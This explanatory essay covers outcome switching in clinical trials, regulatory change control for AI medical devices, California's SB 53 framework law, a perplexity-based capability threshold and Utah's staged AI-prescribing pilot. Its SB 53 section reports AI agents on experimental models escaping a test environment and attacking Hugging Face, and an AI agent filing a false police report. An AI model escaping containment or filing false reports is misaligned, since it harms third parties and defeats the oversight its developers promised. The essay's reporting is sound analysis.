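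Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether five leading medical journals listed as CONSORT endorsers enforced its rule that authors declare changes to a trial's outcomes. They compared all 67 trials that the journals published during six weeks in late 2015 with their protocols or registry entries. The team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared it, so the study measured only undeclared switches.

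Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy, but most of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes rather than main ones. Authors left out 45% of the 818 secondary outcomes they had planned, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying so. They did better with main outcomes, reporting 74 of 97 correctly, but 13 trials left out at least one altogether.

The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

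| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on main outcomes but rejected every letter. Its editors replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the researchers one to seven hours per trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that early plans can turn out to be wrong. They were right about early plans, but the guidelines already allow any change that authors declare. Goldacre and colleagues added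 two outcomes at the end of their own study and declared the change in their paper.

Five journals over six weeks is a small sample, and it is more than ten years old, but other studies have found similar problems. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a systematic review of 27 studies in which the median share of trials with a main-outcome discrepancy was 31%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found such discrepancies in 26.7% of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. The most common one was in the timing of the measurement, which is easy to overlook.

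Registration has not stopped researchers from switching outcomes, but it makes the switches detectable if somebody checks and an editor is willing to publish what they find. Without the registries, nobody could have counted the switches. A reader can also check any single trial in a few hours.

Nobody seems to have counted how often trials of AI report the outcomes they planned. In the nearest recent work, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) scored trials and trial protocols against versions of the reporting guidelines adapted for AI. They assessed how fully researchers had described the AI, not whether those researchers had reported their planned outcomes. A count would be useful because the choice of definition alone can change a sepsis model's score considerably, as Dutta and colleagues found.

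### When a changed product needs a new assessment

A registry entry covers one trial, while a medical device may stay on sale for years as its maker changes it. In the United States, the maker of a typical device must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. This rule works better for a product that rarely changes, such as an artificial hip, than for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

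Congress therefore allowed makers to get changes approved in advance. The FDA's current guidance on doing this for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. An earlier version of the guidance (FDA, 2024) described such plans as often the least burdensome way to keep improving a device while still providing reasonable assurance that it is safe. Once the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application for each, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

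For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it on each hospital's patients twice a year, and to release a new version only if its AUROC on new patients at that hospital is at least 0.85. The maker can then change the model but not the standard it has to meet. The plan wouldn't cover using the model on children or letting it order antibiotics by itself, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

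The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses two terms to address the same problem. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents, sales materials and public statements. If the manual says "prompt for nurses" and the brochure says "automatic diagnosis", both count. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either alters the intended purpose or affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment, the check it has to pass before sale.

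| Change | US rules for a typical medical device | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| New task or new kind of patient | Usually a new application | New assessment |
| Retraining within an agreed plan | No new application | No new assessment |
| Unplanned retraining | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance |
| Dropping some approved uses | Usually no new application | Possibly a new assessment, because the purpose has changed |
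| Different patients arrive but the software stays the same | No new application | No new assessment |

Either change in the last two rows can weaken a safety claim. A device whose maker drops half its uses may keep its old approval, even though much of the evidence came from the dropped uses. If a hospital opens a cancer unit, it will use its sepsis model on patients who hardly appeared in the tests, although the maker has changed nothing. Makers have to monitor their products after sale, which may reveal the problem, but neither set of rules requires a new assessment when the unit opens.

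American device makers also make the initial decision about whether a change is significant. If they think it isn't, they record their reasons in their own files, which an FDA inspector might not read. A 2016 law exempts certain programs from device rules if they give clinicians advice they can check for themselves, so vendors have a reason to redescribe diagnostic software as advisory. The FDA limited this for sepsis in 2022, when it included software that raises sepsis alarms in its examples of devices.

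There is little public evidence about how well agreed-change plans work, and nobody appears to have compared them with what makers later did, as COMPare did for trials. The European rules are even less tested, because no maker of hospital software has yet had to repeat an assessment under the AI Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties reach AI in medical devices in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this to August 2028. Until the duties apply, Europe's older medical device law governs changes to such products.

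### Laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) treats an AI company's safety framework a little like a trial protocol. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

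This makes most of an open revision compulsory, because the developer has to announce the change and explain it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But it doesn't require the justification to be good or the new threshold to be as cautious as the old one. A developer could double its capability threshold, write that the old one was impractical, and still comply. It could also change the framework on March 1, release a model the next day and justify the change at the end of the month. The law permits changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause and came with a same-day explanation.

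The law adds a requirement that developers keep the promises in their frameworks until they change them. In an early dispute that began in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The watchdog read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any such model, while OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring them only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

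No public ruling has settled the OpenAI dispute. Whichever side is right, the case shows that a company can get the same result by reinterpreting a threshold after testing a model as by raising the threshold. If it only reinterprets the threshold, the document doesn't change, so the company may not have to justify the decision to anyone. A trial registry has the same weakness when an entry is too vague to show whether the researchers switched outcomes.

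The state has since sued OpenAI over a separate incident. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on the company's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a formal demand for information and said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. The state filed the lawsuit on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

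The complaint alleges that OpenAI put safeguards on the models it released but deliberately left them out or removed them during training and experiments. If this is true, evidence about the safeguards in ChatGPT could not support a safety claim about the experimental models. The complaint also says that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

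*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. The complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

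Four nonprofit groups filed a similar suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites the July attack and lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to Philadelphia's police. Laws against misleading the public may work better against quiet redefinition than laws about frameworks, because a court can consider what people understood from a statement as well as what a policy document said. California's action over Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance software worked this way.

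As amended, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it is not due to take effect until January 1, 2027, so no one could have violated it yet.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to log each change to its framework, with a version number, the date, and how and why it made the change. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version within five business days. The office should therefore learn of a change sooner than the Californian public, though the European public may see only a summary.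 The Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it has announced no fine over a changed framework.

### A shared yardstick for capability

These laws let each company choose its own measure of danger, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their thresholds for AI research differently. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Before developers train a model to chat or use tools, they train it to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains about that fragment. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

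Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on private code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, AI developers would agree on a series of limits. They would not cross the first until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone.

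A single agreed measure would make it harder for a company to pick whichever of 20 benchmarks suits it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate and credits OpenAI with publishing figures that help its competitors. A METR employee quoted there is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure, but prefers it to a limit on computing power because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

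Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so different companies' losses aren't comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model might have a loss of 0.80 on one company's code and 0.90 on another's. His figures also show that loss doesn't capture ability gained later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because o1 gained its extra ability after the prediction stage.

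That later stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. If the limit applied only to prediction, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

An outside body could address the first objection by keeping one secret set of code and testing every company's models on it. Kaplan himself suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject names anyone who would check the figures. The o1 example is harder to answer because it concerns construct validity. A limit at 0.904 would have left both models on the same side of it. Perplexity could still be useful as an alarm, where crossing a limit requires action but staying below it doesn't count as evidence that a model is safe.

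### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah has tried setting the steps in advance for a much smaller risk. Since October 5, 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to adults there without an office visit. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages.

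| Stage | Patients | Doctor's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients, until October 5, 2027 | Reviews a sample each week |

If doctors record each prescription they reject or correct during the first stage, the company can count the AI's own errors and not only the harm that gets past the doctor. Tesla's supervised miles lack this evidence. The count is directly relevant to the second stage, when the AI will issue prescriptions by itself. It will be too low if the doctors get used to approving everything, so somebody should occasionally include a wrong prescription to see whether they notice.

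By the rule of three, however, 100 prescriptions without a dangerous error would rule out only error rates above 3%, and 500 would rule out only rates above 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable for a skin cream, because most mistakes are mild and reversible, but they would be far too high for a drug that can stop the heart. ASCO AI in Oncology also mentions no error rate that would send the pilot back a stage, although the safety protocol attached to the state's agreement may set one. A schedule based on patient counts alone would not show whether the company had treated those patients well.

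Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like the Queensland figure, this measures agreement and doesn't show whether anyone's skin improved. If the figure holds in the second stage, doctors will disagree with up to 20 of the first 500 prescriptions, and they will discover each disagreement only after the AI has issued the prescription.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes quiet changes difficult because it allows only the services described in Nolla's proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. Nolla can't imply that the state endorses its product or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. However, the state can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot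 raises questions about whether the app is a medical device and whether it needed the FDA's permission first.

### Auditing a claim after the goal has changed

Most readers will never see a contract or a registry entry, but they can do a rough version of this check themselves. For example, a hypothetical company promised a group of hospitals an alarm that would automatically diagnose sepsis and order antibiotics. The alarm fell short, and the company now sells it as a prompt for nurses.

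The first step is to write out the old and new success criteria part by part. The old one will be in press releases, contracts or archived web pages. Marking a missing part "not stated" is better than guessing, because the company can fill it in later.

| Part | Old criterion | New criterion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose sepsis and order antibiotics | Prompt a nurse to check for sepsis | Smaller task |
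| Conditions of use | Adults in every department | Adults on general wards | Emergency and intensive care dropped |
| Human role | None | A nurse examines the patient and a doctor decides on treatment | Two people added |
| Measure | Sepsis-3 cases flagged before staff start treatment | Cases billed as sepsis and flagged at any time | Easier measure |
| Threshold | 90% | 80% | Lower |
| Deadline | January 2026 | June 2026 | Five months later |

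The next step is to look for evidence collected under the new parts. Suppose the company tested the alarm on past patients, 1,000 of whom met the Sepsis-3 definition. It flagged 700 (70%) before staff began treatment, well short of the promised 90%. But only 400 of the 1,000 were on general wards, and the alarm flagged 220 of those (55%) in time. The other 480 timely flags came from departments where the company no longer sells the alarm.

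Each claim in the brochure then gets one of four labels. A claim is kept if evidence from the new conditions supports it at full strength, and weakened if that evidence supports only a lower or less certain figure. It is unsupported, though it may still be true, if the company still makes it but has no evidence that fits the new criterion. A claim is withdrawn if the company has told people it no longer makes that claim.

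| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of alerts reach the ward within a minute | 9,950 of 10,000 alerts timed on general wards | Kept |
| The alarm catches 85% of sepsis cases | 170 of 200 billed cases, flagged at any time; 220 of 400 Sepsis-3 cases flagged before treatment | Weakened, to 55% |
| At most one patient in 100 gets unnecessary antibiotics because of the alarm | A test at the old setting, which raised far fewer false alarms | Unsupported |
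| The alarm cuts deaths from sepsis by a fifth | A pilot in which a specialist nurse answered every alert at once | Unsupported |
| The alarm diagnoses sepsis automatically | A dated notice to customers that it does not | Withdrawn |

The 85% figure is accurate for billed cases, but it includes patients whom the alarm flagged after a doctor had already started treating them, so a nurse needs the 55% figure. With 400 patients, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

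The antibiotics claim may no longer hold, even though a doctor now has to agree to the treatment. When the company stopped ordering drugs automatically, it also made the prompt more sensitive, and the prompt now goes off wrongly for ten patients in 100 instead of one. If doctors treat more than a tenth of these wrongly flagged patients as a precaution, the claim is false. The company could find out by checking prescriptions on a few wards for a month.

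Deaths are harder to study. The pilot's specialist nurse only answered alerts, while a nurse on a general ward may also have eight patients to care for and phone calls to answer. Suppose ward nurses examine the patient promptly after 60% of alerts, and are as likely to respond to a correct alert as to a false one. The alarm then leads to an early examination in 0.55 × 0.6, or 33%, of sepsis cases. That could still save lives, but staff have to notice the other two-thirds themselves. If the hospitals cut back on routine checks because they expected automatic diagnosis, they should restore those checks.
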